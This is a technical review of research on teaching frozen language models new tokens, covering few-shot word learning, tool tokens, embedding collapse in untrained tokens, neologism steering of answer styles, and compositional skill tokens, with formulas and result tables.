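*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor method, Minnow, which replaces the separate embedding for each new word with a single placeholder token shared by all of them. The model infers the token's meaning each time from example sentences in the prompt.

Each training text consists of five sentences that use the same word, such as "ski", with that word replaced by a placeholder token. The model learns to predict each sentence from those before it. In the next text, the placeholder stands for a different word, so its vector can't store the meaning of any one word. The researchers kept Llama-3 8B frozen and trained only the input and output embeddings of the placeholder and of a token that separates the sentences. These four vectors contain about 16,000 numbers in total.

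For words held out from training, the model was given a sentence with the word missing and four sets of examples. It picked the matching set 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the original Llama with the made-up word "dax" as the placeholder. Because a shared topic can reveal the matching set, a second test used unrelated sentences and checked only whether the model had learned the word's part of speech. After "She daxed at the group", the model should find "dax" more likely as a verb than as a noun in a new sentence. The original Llama was right 64% of the time on this test, and the trained model 83%.

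Minnow also improved the definitions a model wrote. Wang and colleagues used Teehan and colleagues' set of words and scored each definition out of 100 by its overlap with the correct one. With one example sentence, Minnow raised the instruction-tuned Llama-3's score from 17.6 to 20.7. CoLLEGe had scored 16.5 with one sentence, but it used the older LLaMA-2, so part of the difference is due to the underlying model.

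The four vectors contain nothing about skiing or any other test word, and the meanings of these words come almost entirely from the prompt and the frozen layers. The vectors appear to act as something like an instruction to treat the token as an unknown word and infer its meaning from the examples. Llama could already do this to some extent, and the trained vectors make it do so more reliably.

Most of the test words were real, and Llama may have recognised them from their contexts. The exceptions were 33 "chimeras", invented concepts that each blend two existing things, such as a cello and a bagpipe. The model read four sentences about a chimera and wrote another, and GPT-4o judged which version of the model wrote the better one. Minnow won 55% of the comparisons and lost 42% when it started from the base Llama-3, but it won only 36% and lost 52% with the instruction-tuned Llama-3. For the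 cello-bagpipe blend, Minnow used the word to name a movement in a piece of music, which is a reasonable guess about the topic but misses that the thing is an instrument. With so few concepts, the results don't show whether Minnow helps with meanings that are really new.

### Tokens that the model only writes

Lampinen and McClelland found that output embeddings are easier to learn than input embeddings. To let a frozen model use external tools such as a calculator, *ToolkenGPT* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives each tool a token called a "toolken". Each toolken has an output embedding but no input embedding.

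Suppose the model is calculating the area of a square room with sides of 16 feet. After it writes "the area is", the token for squaring, called a toolken, gets the highest score. The program then pauses generation and gives the model a second prompt with worked examples of the squaring tool, and the model fills in the number 16. The tool returns 256, the program inserts this into the text, and the model continues with "square feet". The model never has to read the toolken, because the result replaces it in the text.

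Training uses texts like the finished sentence. At the position where "256" begins, the correct answer becomes the squaring token, and the loss ignores the remaining digits. Since the text contains only old tokens, the model's states don't depend on the new vectors, and gradients don't have to be sent back through the layers. Training therefore takes little more computation than running the model. In one comparison on LLaMA-7B, ToolkenGPT took two minutes to train on one consumer graphics card, while LoRA took 40 minutes on eight data-centre cards. LoRA was somewhat more accurate, solving 62% of one-step arithmetic problems to ToolkenGPT's 55%.

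ToolkenGPT's advantage over prompting grows with the number of tools. With four arithmetic operations, ToolkenGPT solved 33% of a set of word problems, and a method that explains the tools in the prompt solved 32%. With 13 operations, ToolkenGPT solved 73% of one-step problems, compared with 57% for the prompting method. Both did poorly on problems with several steps, where ToolkenGPT solved 15% and the prompting method 6%.

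In a further test, the tools were database look-ups, such as one that returns the winner of a competition. With 30 tools to choose from, accuracy was 56% with ten real training examples per tool, 90% with twenty and 95% with forty. With forty examples per tool written by ChatGPT, it was only 52%. So learning a tool in this test took a few dozen good examples rather than a handful.

A toolken can also learn a rule that its name doesn't suggest. In a simulated household, "sit" means to sit on something, and the simulator doesn't allow sitting on a desk. When asked to plan for someone who sits at a desk, the prompted models told the agent to sit on the desk. ToolkenGPT had learned from examples to choose the chair. Over 50 test tasks, 68% of its plans succeeded, compared with 38% for the best alternative.

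Under the update rule above, training a toolken means finding a direction that separates the frozen model's states in which the tool is useful from those in which it isn't. If the model's state before "256" did not already reflect that a square should come next, no output embedding could pick it out. A toolken therefore encodes when to use a tool, and the external program determines what the tool does.

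### Tokens that nobody has trained

Each toolken had examples that showed when to write it. A token without such training is very hard for a transformer to write, even when it appears in the prompt. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on logic puzzles of the form "If A then B. A. Is B true?", in which the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. Each symbol was a single token, and 100 tokens never appeared in training. The models solved new puzzles with familiar symbols. When a puzzle contained an unseen token, the standard transformer left it out of its reasoning or wrote a familiar one instead. For example, it copied a rule ending in the unseen token as one ending in "perfect". As a result, it often answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

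Part of the cause is that the model has learned never to write these tokens. By the update rule, a token that is never the correct answer is only ever pushed away from the model's states. Lazić and colleagues found a further problem, which is that all such tokens get almost the same push. Their vectors end up nearly identical. For two unseen tokens $i$ and $j$, they proved that a step of gradient descent changes the distance between the output embeddings by at most a known factor:

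$$\lVert u_i^{\text{new}} - u_j^{\text{new}} \rVert \le \bigl(1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p\bigr)\,\lVert u_i - u_j \rVert.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, $r$ is the maximum length of the final state, and $p$ is the highest probability the model gives to either token on the training data. As the model learns that the tokens never occur, $p$ approaches zero. Once $r^2 p$ falls below $\lambda$, the factor is below 1 and the two vectors move closer at every step. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the collapse also appeared with AdamW, the method most developers use, and even without weight decay.

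The models in this study used the same embedding table for input and output, so the collapse affected input as well as output. If a puzzle has three unseen symbols with nearly the same vector, the model can hardly tell them apart.

The remedy has three parts:

- **Copying.** An extra attention layer adds the input embeddings of earlier tokens directly to the final state, which raises the score of any token that the layer attends to. The token's vector no longer has to survive the trip through all the other layers.
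- **Variety.** The training puzzles draw on thousands of different symbols, so the model can't rely on particular ones.
- **Separation.** The embeddings stay frozen at their random starting values, which are almost at right angles to one another, or the training program resets them every 100 steps.

With copying and enough variety, the model could handle one unseen symbol, but it failed when all the symbols were unseen unless the researchers also froze or reset the embeddings. All three changes are made during the original training, so they can't fix an existing language model. Freezing the embeddings also made small models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

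The collapse occurs in released models. Google's Gemma 3 has 99 spare tokens. In the version with 1 billion parameters, their embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to one another, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest version, with 27 billion, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version on logic puzzles, using different tokens as symbols. It reached 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives, but needed about 5,000 with the spare tokens. All the model's weights were trainable in that experiment, so its layers could adapt to the poor starting vectors, which the layers of a frozen model can't do.

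The collapse matters when several new tokens reuse spare rows, because they can be confused with one another. It matters less for a single new word. Wang and colleagues used two reserved tokens of Llama-3 and first replaced their vectors with the vocabulary average. This removes the effects of the original training on those vectors, but both tokens then start at the same point, and only further training separates them.

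The simplest way to avoid the problems of having the model generate a new token is to train only an input embedding for it, as Hewitt and colleagues do. *Concept Tokens* (2026) does the same, using definitions of a concept. In both cases, the new token can affect the output only through how the frozen layers process it as input.

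## Can a new token change how a model answers, and can the model say what the token means?

A new token that a frozen model can take as input but not generate may still change everything the model writes after it. When the token fills the blank in "Give me a ___ answer", the model may reply in one sentence, flatter the user or get the facts wrong, depending on how the token was trained. Researchers call training such tokens neologism learning, and they can also ask the model what the new word means.

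### Words for concepts without a name

The idea comes from a 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, in which Hewitt and colleagues treat understanding AI as a communication problem. They assume that people and models divide the world into different concepts. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised human experts and may have rested on a pattern that people had no concept for. A new word would let people refer to such a concept before they understood it. It would also remind them that the machine's concept may differ from the nearest human one, a possibility that a familiar label such as "sentiment" tends to hide.

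Hewitt and colleagues answer two objections to adding new words. The first is that a long description in existing words can stand in for any missing word. They accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are hard to combine, whereas a word like "house" also gives us "houseboat" and "courthouse". The second is that better models will come to share our concepts anyway, but they expect models that surpass people to diverge from our concepts. The first objection is more serious for a trained vector, because the new token is just an abbreviation if a short English phrase does the same job.

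Their first trials used Gemma 2B, a small Google model. In one, a new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the length requirement on the test questions with "ensure", but did so much more often with the new word. Another new word stood for variety. When asked for a number between 1 and 9, Gemma usually chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having hit a randomly chosen target, compared with 69% after ten uniformly random guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses far more varied.

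### Chosen and rejected answers

In the follow-up paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They took 700 questions from the LIMA collection and had a stronger model answer each one three times with an added instruction, such as "Be as concise as possible". This gave 2,100 training examples for each behaviour.

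Gemma's prompt was the original question, without the added instruction, followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the blank. Each prompt came with a chosen answer that showed the behaviour and a rejected answer typical of what Gemma writes by default. Only the contrast between the two answers indicated what the token should mean.

With $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one, $p$ for the model's current probabilities and $p_0$ for its probabilities before training, the loss is

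$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p(y_r \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_0(y_c \mid x)}{p_0(y_r \mid x)}\right) - \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p_0(y_c \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how quickly the benefit levels off.

The first term is the loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* for training models on pairs of answers. It falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before training. Both papers by Hewitt and colleagues have a plus sign before the $p_0$ part of this term, which is evidently a misprint. Rafailov and colleagues subtract that part, as do Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), who use the same method in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning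 for Model Steering*. Subtracting it gives all pairs the same starting loss, whereas adding it would make training largely ignore pairs for which the model already strongly preferred the chosen answer.

The first term can fall even if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops more. In the trials on Gemma 2B, both probabilities did fall, and the model's text degenerated. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a family of losses that also control whether each answer's probability rises or falls. The second term of the loss counteracts the fall in both probabilities by rewarding a rise in the chosen answer's probability.

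### Seven behaviours and five topics

For each behaviour, Hewitt and colleagues measured how far the token moved Gemma from its default answers towards the training answers:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the token} - \text{default score}}{\text{score of the training answers} - \text{default score}}.$$

They tested on 100 other LIMA questions. Flattery, refusal and wrongness are ratings from 1 to 10 by Gemini-2.5-Pro, a larger Google model.

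| Behaviour | Default | Training answers | With the token | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short answers (words) | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Overuse of "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103% |
| Flattery (rating) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal (rating) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
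| Wrong answers (rating) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The average score is 92%, a large effect for one vector. A score above 100% only means that the token pushed the model's answers further than the training answers went. The "short" token, for example, produced answers of 54 words when the training answers had 90.

The loss function accounts for part of this success. With plain next-token prediction on the chosen answers, the average was 70%. Results for short answers, single sentences and wrong answers stayed about the same, but the result for overuse of "like" fell from 103% to 30%, and the result for long answers fell from 37% in this comparison to 4%.

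Hewitt and colleagues also tried teaching Gemma five of the behaviours through the prompt, with ten examples of chosen and rejected answers for a made-up word. This closed 46% of the gap, compared with 101% for the tokens on the same behaviours. The same prompt closed 96% of the gap for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 86% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which are larger models, so Gemma's poor result is partly due to its size. The comparison is also uneven because each token had 2,100 training instances, while the prompt had only ten examples.

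The harder concepts were five topics picked at random from AxBench, a benchmark for methods of steering models. One was islands and geographical locations. When asked how to get promoted, a model with the islands token might write about being surrounded by water with no way to reach the "promotion mainland". A judge model gave each answer up to 2 points each for expressing the concept, fluency and following the instruction, and the three scores were combined into one. Answers using the tokens scored between 1.54 and 1.91, compared with 1.72 to 1.92 for Gemma's answers to prompts that named the topic in English. Only the token for payments and salaries did clearly worse than the English prompt, because its answers followed the instruction less well.

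### Asking the model what the word means

The training examples given to Gemma contained flattering answers but no statement that the token means flattery. The model can still be asked a question containing the token, such as "What are some synonyms for ___?", and Hewitt and colleagues call its answer a self-verbalisation. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) describes an earlier technique for soft prompts, which copies their hidden states into a second prompt that asks for a description. Neologisms don't need this step because they already fit into a sentence.

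A model can make up a plausible answer when asked what a new token means. Hewitt and colleagues therefore used plug-in evaluation, which replaces the token in the original request with the model's explanation of it. If Gemma gives "unrivaled" as a synonym for the flattery token, they ask it for "an unrivaled answer" and measure how flattering the answer is.

To get longer explanations, the experimenters asked Gemma twelve questions. These asked for synonyms, a description of such answers, their tone, and an instruction that would cause the behaviour. Each question also included the usual "Give me a ___ answer", and the experimenters wrote the first words of Gemma's reply so that it would answer the question. Gemini-2.5-Flash then compared these replies with Gemma's replies to nearly the same questions without the token, and condensed the first set into one instruction.

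The table shows how much of the gap the explanations closed, in per cent, along with the word whose embedding each token started from.

| Behaviour | Starting word | First three synonyms | First synonym | Best synonym | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy | −1 | 24 | 39 |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate | 36 | 58 | 110 |
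| Single sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record | 86 | 86 | 98 |
| Overuse of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated | 2 | 5 | 32 |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon | 17 | 33 | 100 |
| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient | 23 | 44 | 76 |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little | 13 | 24 | 127 |
| Average | | | 25 | 39 | 83 |

The long descriptions also help explain the one weak token. When a detailed English paragraph asked for exhaustive treatment, Gemma's answers averaged 1,061 words, hardly more than the 1,046 words with the token. The frozen model, rather than the vector, therefore probably limits the length of the answers.

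Many of the synonyms seem to come from the starting word rather than the training. The token for overusing "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which have nothing to do with overusing "like". Its best synonym was "single", at 5%. The token for short answers started from "accurate", and its first synonyms were "exact" and "precise". Asking for an "accurate" answer already closes 27% of that gap, so the 36% for "exact" is only a small improvement. In one reply about the single-sentence token, Gemma offered an example of an "accurate" answer, "as you requested".

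So training can change what a vector does in one kind of sentence while leaving much of its old meaning in place in another. The later layers receive the same vector in both cases but evidently use different parts of it. This doesn't always happen. Park and colleagues trained a token for child-friendly answers on Mistral 7B, starting from the embedding of "general". When they asked for synonyms, the model gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple", which fit the training data rather than the starting word.

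The 83% for long descriptions is more impressive, but Gemma's understanding of its tokens doesn't account for all of it. Every question also asked for an answer in the trained style, so the replies showed the behaviour as well as describing it, and Gemini could infer it from those examples. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", and it probably happened with flattery too. Asked what such responses are, Gemma once wrongly described "a deliberate, almost robotic" and overly formal way of speaking, and twice wrongly described a playful way of avoiding a direct answer. The questions about tone produced some accurate descriptions, such as a promise of "playful admiration", but several of the replies also complimented the user at length. Gemini's summary, which began with an instruction to compliment the user, closed 100% of the gap.

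Plug-in evaluation can also count two different behaviours as the same. For wrong answers, the stronger model had written replies with factual or other errors. Gemma described its token as a lack of coherent answers and "a digital shrug", and Gemini turned this into an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such replies are wrong, which explains the 127%, but they differ from confident false statements. The test shows that an explanation has a similar effect to the token on one measure, but it doesn't establish that the two have the same meaning.

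When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe child-friendly answers, its self-verbalisations sometimes included made-up words, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, Park and colleagues had not blocked the model from writing the new token. They suggest that the made-up words were failed attempts to write the token, and that these failed because it had never appeared in an answer during training.

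### "Give me a lack answer"

The idea for plug-in evaluation came from an informal experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence token. The response described the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a pronunciation, and listed words for absence, including "no", "void" and "lack".

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, reports that the researchers first took "lack" for a failure but tried it in a prompt anyway. When asked for a "lack answer", Gemma wrote 15.8 sentences on average instead of 42.9, which closes about 65% of the gap to the training answers. Its recipe for tiramisu read "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The post adds that the trained token produces the same terse tone, but an explicit request for a single sentence doesn't.

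The word also worked on a different model, cutting Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Gemini never had the trained vector, so the effect came from the ordinary English word that Gemma had generated. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym because it causes the same behaviour in models but people see no relation in meaning.

Not every noun in that position shortens Gemma's answers. "Record" had no effect, and "citation" cut the average only to 37.1 sentences. There is no comparable check for Gemini. Hewitt and colleagues know of no synonym for brevity that shares a subtoken with "lack", which makes it less likely that the models take it for a fragment of a word like "laconic".

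The synonym may not be only for machines. A person asked for a "lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and keep the answer short. "Unrivaled" is also a plausible word for flattery. The finding is still useful because a false explanation (the token isn't Greek) led to a word that does control the model, so how sensible an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it works. According to the blog post, nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned in this way.

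### Negation and combination

If the token works like a word, other words should be able to modify it. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with five of the behaviours. Tokens trained only on "Give me a ___ answer" closed 101% of the gap in that sentence, but an average of 75% across different wordings, such as "Answer in a ___ manner". Some of what the vector learned was evidently tied to the training sentence.

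The score for negated requests was 100% minus the share of the gap closed, so a model that ignored the token would get a perfect score. The tokens scored 76%, meaning that adding "not" removed roughly three-quarters of the effect, even though the token and "not" had never occurred together in training. An unfamiliar sentence alone weakens the effect by only about a quarter, so the frozen layers do seem to apply "not" to the new word. In a similar example from the position paper, Gemma 2B refused to give a tiramisu recipe when asked for an answer that was "extremely not" the quality its new word stood for.

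Park and colleagues found that Mistral explained language processing in simple terms with the child-friendly token, more technically with "not" before it, and more technically still with "anti-". This is only one example, and the rejected answers in training were highly technical, so training had already pushed the vector away from technical language.

Combining two new words is harder. With tokens trained on a single sentence, requests like "a ___ and ___ answer" closed 52% of the gap on average. Hewitt and colleagues then trained for about ten times as many steps with ten positive and six negative wordings, swapping the chosen and rejected answers for the negative ones. This raised the share of the gap closed to 76% for two-word requests, 96% for single words in varied sentences and 89% for negation. Park and colleagues used only one sentence in training. When they combined their two tokens,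 the answers remained short, at 82 words, but the child-friendly token closed only 23% of its gap, compared with 69% on its own.

One possible cause of such trouble is the length, or norm, of the trained vectors. Hewitt and colleagues found that it could become unusually large, as also happened with CoLLEGe and Token Distillation. A very long vector may drown out what the layers add to it, including information from neighbouring words. To prevent this, they added a penalty to the loss,

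$$0.1 \cdot \max(\lVert e_w \rVert - 1,\; 0),$$

which is zero until the norm exceeds 1. Single words in varied sentences then closed 105% of the gap, but two-word requests fell back from 76% to 54%. Long vectors can't be the whole explanation for the difficulty with combinations.

A much larger test suggests that a model can learn to combine behaviours as a separate skill. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one token for each of 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in German, in capitals or in 50 to 70 words. They trained each token's vector to make the frozen model produce the same predictions as it does when given the instruction in English. They then froze these vectors and trained one more token, for "and", on pairs of behaviours.

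The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every requirement. The familiar pairs appeared in the training of the "and" token. Each new triple includes at least one behaviour absent from that training.

| Form of the request | Familiar pairs | New triples |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 33.2 |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 47.1 |
| Tokens joined by the trained "and" | 90.9 | 59.5 |
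| Instructions in English | 90.7 | 54.0 |
| Trained tokens plus English instructions | 92.2 | 62.9 |

When the tokens were placed side by side, accuracy on triples differed by an average of 56 percentage points between the best and worst order. With English instructions, the difference was 18 points. Each token was trained alone at the end of a question, without other new tokens beside it. The trained "and" apparently compensates for some of this, even for behaviours and numbers of tokens that were not in its training.

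The advantage over English holds only in some models. Tokens with the trained "and" also beat instructions on new triples in the other Qwen3 models and in SmolLM3-3B. The two methods tied in Llama-3.2-3B, and instructions did slightly better in the larger Llama model, OLMo-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Using tokens and instructions together beat instructions alone in all seven models that Radevski and colleagues compared, which suggests that the vectors don't just duplicate the effect of the English text.

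### New meaning, or a new handle on an old behaviour?

Nearly all of these tokens stand for something that a short English phrase can express, and the training answers came from a model that was given that phrase. For AxBench, Hewitt and colleagues sampled the answers from Gemma itself after telling it the topic in English, so the token could only learn to trigger what Gemma already did on request. The same is true of Radevski and colleagues' behaviour tokens. In both cases, as with Token Distillation, a perfect result would reproduce how the original model behaves when prompted in English.

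The most informative comparison is therefore with a plain instruction, and Park and colleagues made it by giving Mistral the instructions they had used to generate the training data. The token added nothing that English lacked for either short or child-friendly answers. The instruction closed 94.8% of the gap for short answers, compared with 95.5% for the token, and 85.7% for child-friendly answers, compared with 69.2% for the token.

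The length word for Gemma 2B is different because the English request failed completely. The model could write 600 words, but "ensure" did not make it do so. This failure and the terse tone that no request for a single sentence produced are good evidence that a vector can trigger behaviour that the obvious phrase doesn't, which makes the token more than an abbreviation. The behaviour still comes from the frozen layers, though, and a cleverer phrase might trigger it too, as "lack" did.

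Two other words stand for concepts that are hard to put into English. For the first, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma 2B answer 50 questions seven times each and rate its own answers from 1 to 5. They used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one, so the word stood for whatever Gemma itself rates as good. Answers averaged 3.8 when the request was for something "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when it was for something "extremely not" good. The difference is small, although Gemma rated most answers 4 anyway. Without a rating for the ordinary word "good", we can't tell whether the new word captured anything particular to Gemma.

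Hewitt and colleagues trained three new words together on Gemma-3-4B-IT. One meant "short", one meant "numerical", for answers with more numbers, and the most interesting meant "likely", for answers to which the stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. A likely answer had to have an average log-probability per byte at least 0.03 above that of a reference answer. People can state this definition, but a writer would have almost no idea how to follow it. Gemma produced likely answers only 28% of the time when given five examples in the prompt, compared with 67% when given the trained word.

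The success is less clear when one looks at all the combinations. The table gives the percentage of answers with each property.

| New words in the request | Short | Numerical | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 74 | 33 | 72 |
| numerical | 5 | 97 | 10 |
| likely | 63 | 29 | 67 |
| short, numerical | 40 | 89 | 55 |
| short, likely | 66 | 15 | 74 |
| numerical, likely | 4 | 77 | 24 |
| all three | 39 | 47 | 67 |

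The word "short" produced more likely answers than "likely" did, and most answers produced with "likely" were short. Gemini often assigns short answers a higher probability, and many of the training examples were both short and likely, so "likely" might mean little more than "short".

Hewitt and colleagues argue against this by pointing to requests that combine "likely" with "numerical". Adding "likely" to a request for "numerical" answers raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24%, while the share of short answers stayed at about 4%, so the word has some effect beyond brevity. But the share of numerical answers fell from 97% to 77%, and adding "likely" to "short, numerical" cut it from 89% to 47%. Answers full of numbers are rarely likely, so "likely" may have just weakened the request for numbers. Ruling this out would require comparing answers of similar length with similar amounts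 of numbers. Even if "likely" passed that test, it would still be selecting among answers that Gemma could already write.

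## Can a new token teach a procedure the model could not carry out?

Procedures are a stricter test than answer styles because each problem has one correct solution and experimenters can choose what the model knows beforehand. In a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Berthon and colleagues trained tokens they call skill neologisms, each standing for an operation such as rotating a string of digits. They then tested whether a frozen model could combine these tokens with operations it had already learned.

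### Words that already name a procedure

They began with existing words. Four models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, saw three solved problems and had to complete a fourth:

- 101 011 = 110
- 100 110 = 010
- 011 001 = 010
- 111 010 = ?

The operation is XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, so the answer is 101. Putting the word "XOR" in the prompt helped the models. The rarer word "XNOR" didn't help on the corresponding problems for XNOR, which gives the opposite bits.

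The word adds no information here, since the three examples already cover all four possible pairs of bits. It seems to help by prompting the model to use a procedure it associates with the word. A model that can do XOR only has to flip each bit of the result to do XNOR, so its trouble with the rarer word may come more from not associating the word with the procedure than from being unable to carry it out.

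### Seven known operations and two new ones

The main experiment uses strings of digits. A prompt such as "[ADD]472 =" has the answer 583.

| Operation | Effect on the digits | 472 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| ASC | sorts them in ascending order | 247 |
| DESC | sorts them in descending order | 742 |
| ADD | adds 1 to each, with 9 becoming 0 | 583 |
| SUB | subtracts 1 from each, with 0 becoming 9 | 361 |
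| REV | reverses their order | 274 |
| POL | turns odd digits into 1 and even digits into 0 | 010 |
| ID | changes nothing | 472 |
| SHIFT (new) | moves the last digit to the front | 247 |
| INV-POL (new) | turns odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1 | 101 |

Shifting 472 gives the same result as sorting it, but for 831, SHIFT gives 183 and ASC gives 138. A prompt can also list several operations, which apply from left to right. For example, "[ASC][SHIFT]472" first becomes 247 and then 724.

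Berthon and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on the seven known operations, first with 100,000 single-operation problems and then with 500,000 problems that used one to three operations. The trained model solved all two-digit single-operation problems and 84% of nine-digit ones, a length not included in training. On unseen combinations of three operations, it solved 97% of two-digit problems and 58% of nine-digit ones.

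They then froze the whole model and trained a token for SHIFT and another for INV-POL, separately, on 100,000 problems each. Each token was a row of 20 vectors (17,920 numbers) rather than a single vector. These vectors replaced the text "[SHIFT]" or "[INV-POL]" in the prompt and started from the average embedding of the known operations.

Each training run kept one known operation out of the problems that contained the new token. If that operation was ADD, the new token never appeared in the same problem as "[ADD]", though the frozen model could already add. The test was whether the model could still use the two together. REV was never left out, because the model had failed to apply it to unfamiliar lengths.

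Berthon and colleagues compared the new tokens with two other methods. Prompt tuning trained the same number of vectors from the same starting point but put them before the whole problem, and LoRA trained about 2.9 million parameters inside the model's layers. All three methods were almost perfect when the new operation was combined with one from its own training. With the held-out operation, the new tokens did best, followed by prompt tuning and then LoRA.

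They suggest that LoRA overfitted to the combinations it was trained on, which is plausible because it had 160 times as many trainable parameters as the new tokens. Prompt tuning had exactly as many as the new tokens, so its weaker transfer must come from where its vectors were placed. A vector that replaces an operation's name seems easier to combine with other names than one at the start of the prompt.

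### Practice in combinations

In another experiment, Berthon and colleagues varied the number of operations in the training problems but kept the number of problems the same. The table shows the percentage of two-operation problems the model solved when the new operation was paired with a known operation that had been left out of training.

| Held-out operation | INV-POL, trained alone | INV-POL, trained with up to two others | SHIFT, trained alone | SHIFT, trained with up to two others |
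|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC | 15 | 73 | 48 | 52 |
| DESC | 6 | 80 | 51 | 46 |
| ADD | 0 | 88 | 40 | 92 |
| SUB | 0 | 86 | 42 | 87 |
| ID | 99 | 89 | 46 | 87 |
| POL | 95 | 91 | 51 | 70 |
| Average | 36 | 85 | 46 | 72 |

The average for INV-POL rises from 36% to 85%, but this understates the improvement because a model could solve some of the problems by ignoring the known operation. ID changes nothing, and combining POL with INV-POL in either order gives the same answer as INV-POL alone, which explains the 99% and 95% in those two rows. Without them, the average rises from 5% to 82%. A token trained only on its own was almost useless in combination. Similarly, Gemma's tokens combined better after training in varied sentences.

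The sorting operations, ASC and DESC, make the SHIFT scores less impressive. Shifting a string before sorting it doesn't change the result, and half of the ASC and DESC problems have this order. A model that ignored SHIFT would therefore get about half of them right, and the tested model got 52% right with ASC and 46% with DESC. The published scores aren't broken down by order, so we can't confirm that it ignored SHIFT in these problems. With a third operation in the problem, the scores were 82% and 73%, higher than a model could achieve by ignoring SHIFT, so the model evidently does shift a sorted string some of the time.

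The starting point also matters. Starting from the known operations instead of random vectors raised the score from 70% to 72% for SHIFT and from 63% to 85% for INV-POL. With SUB held out, the random start scored zero. Berthon and colleagues describe the advantage as marginal, which is true only for SHIFT.

Mistakes in the training data did the most harm on problems that combined operations. When the researchers replaced the target operation with a random different one in some problems, performance on INV-POL alone held up until about 40% of the examples were wrong, while performance on problems with two or three operations suffered at 20%.

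### Two skills trained apart

Berthon and colleagues tested whether separately trained tokens can be combined without further training by putting SHIFT and INV-POL in the same prompt. As a baseline, they gave the frozen model between 10 and 100 solved examples of each skill in the prompt. The tokens did clearly better than the baseline for every string length from two to eight digits.

The baseline was probably weak. The small model had just been trained for 600,000 rounds on short problems with no examples in the prompt, and may have lost much of its ability to learn from a prompt. The combination is also easy, because SHIFT moves digits and INV-POL changes each digit separately, so their order doesn't matter. Starting from 472, both orders give 110. Still, the frozen layers applied both sets of vectors, which had never appeared together in training.

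### How many vectors should a word have?

Berthon and colleagues tried between 1 and 200 vectors per skill. With five or more, the model was almost perfect on familiar combinations. On combinations with ADD, which they had held out, accuracy rose up to about 20 vectors and then fell. They conclude that having few vectors forces them to capture the skill itself, while having more leaves room for details of the training problems.

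At the upper end, the cause may simply be prompt length. The model had practised the operations on prompts of at most 128 tokens, and a word of 200 vectors is longer than that by itself. But length can't explain why performance began to fall soon after 20 vectors, or why familiar combinations were unaffected.

More vectors don't always help with soft prompts either. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) trained soft prompts for three small Pythia models to find paths on an 8-by-8 grid. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, had a loss of 3.69 without a soft prompt, 1.08 with one vector, 0.54 with 16 and 0.59 with 64. The paper attributes the higher loss with 64 vectors to stopping training too early, since most of the larger models' losses were still falling.

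*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) varied the length of a soft prompt from zero to eight trained vectors in a model that processes images and text. The best length differed between datasets and followed no clear rule. On one dataset the score fell from 27.6 with no trained vectors to 5.9 with eight, so even a short soft prompt can make performance much worse. The paper recommends including a length of zero in every comparison.

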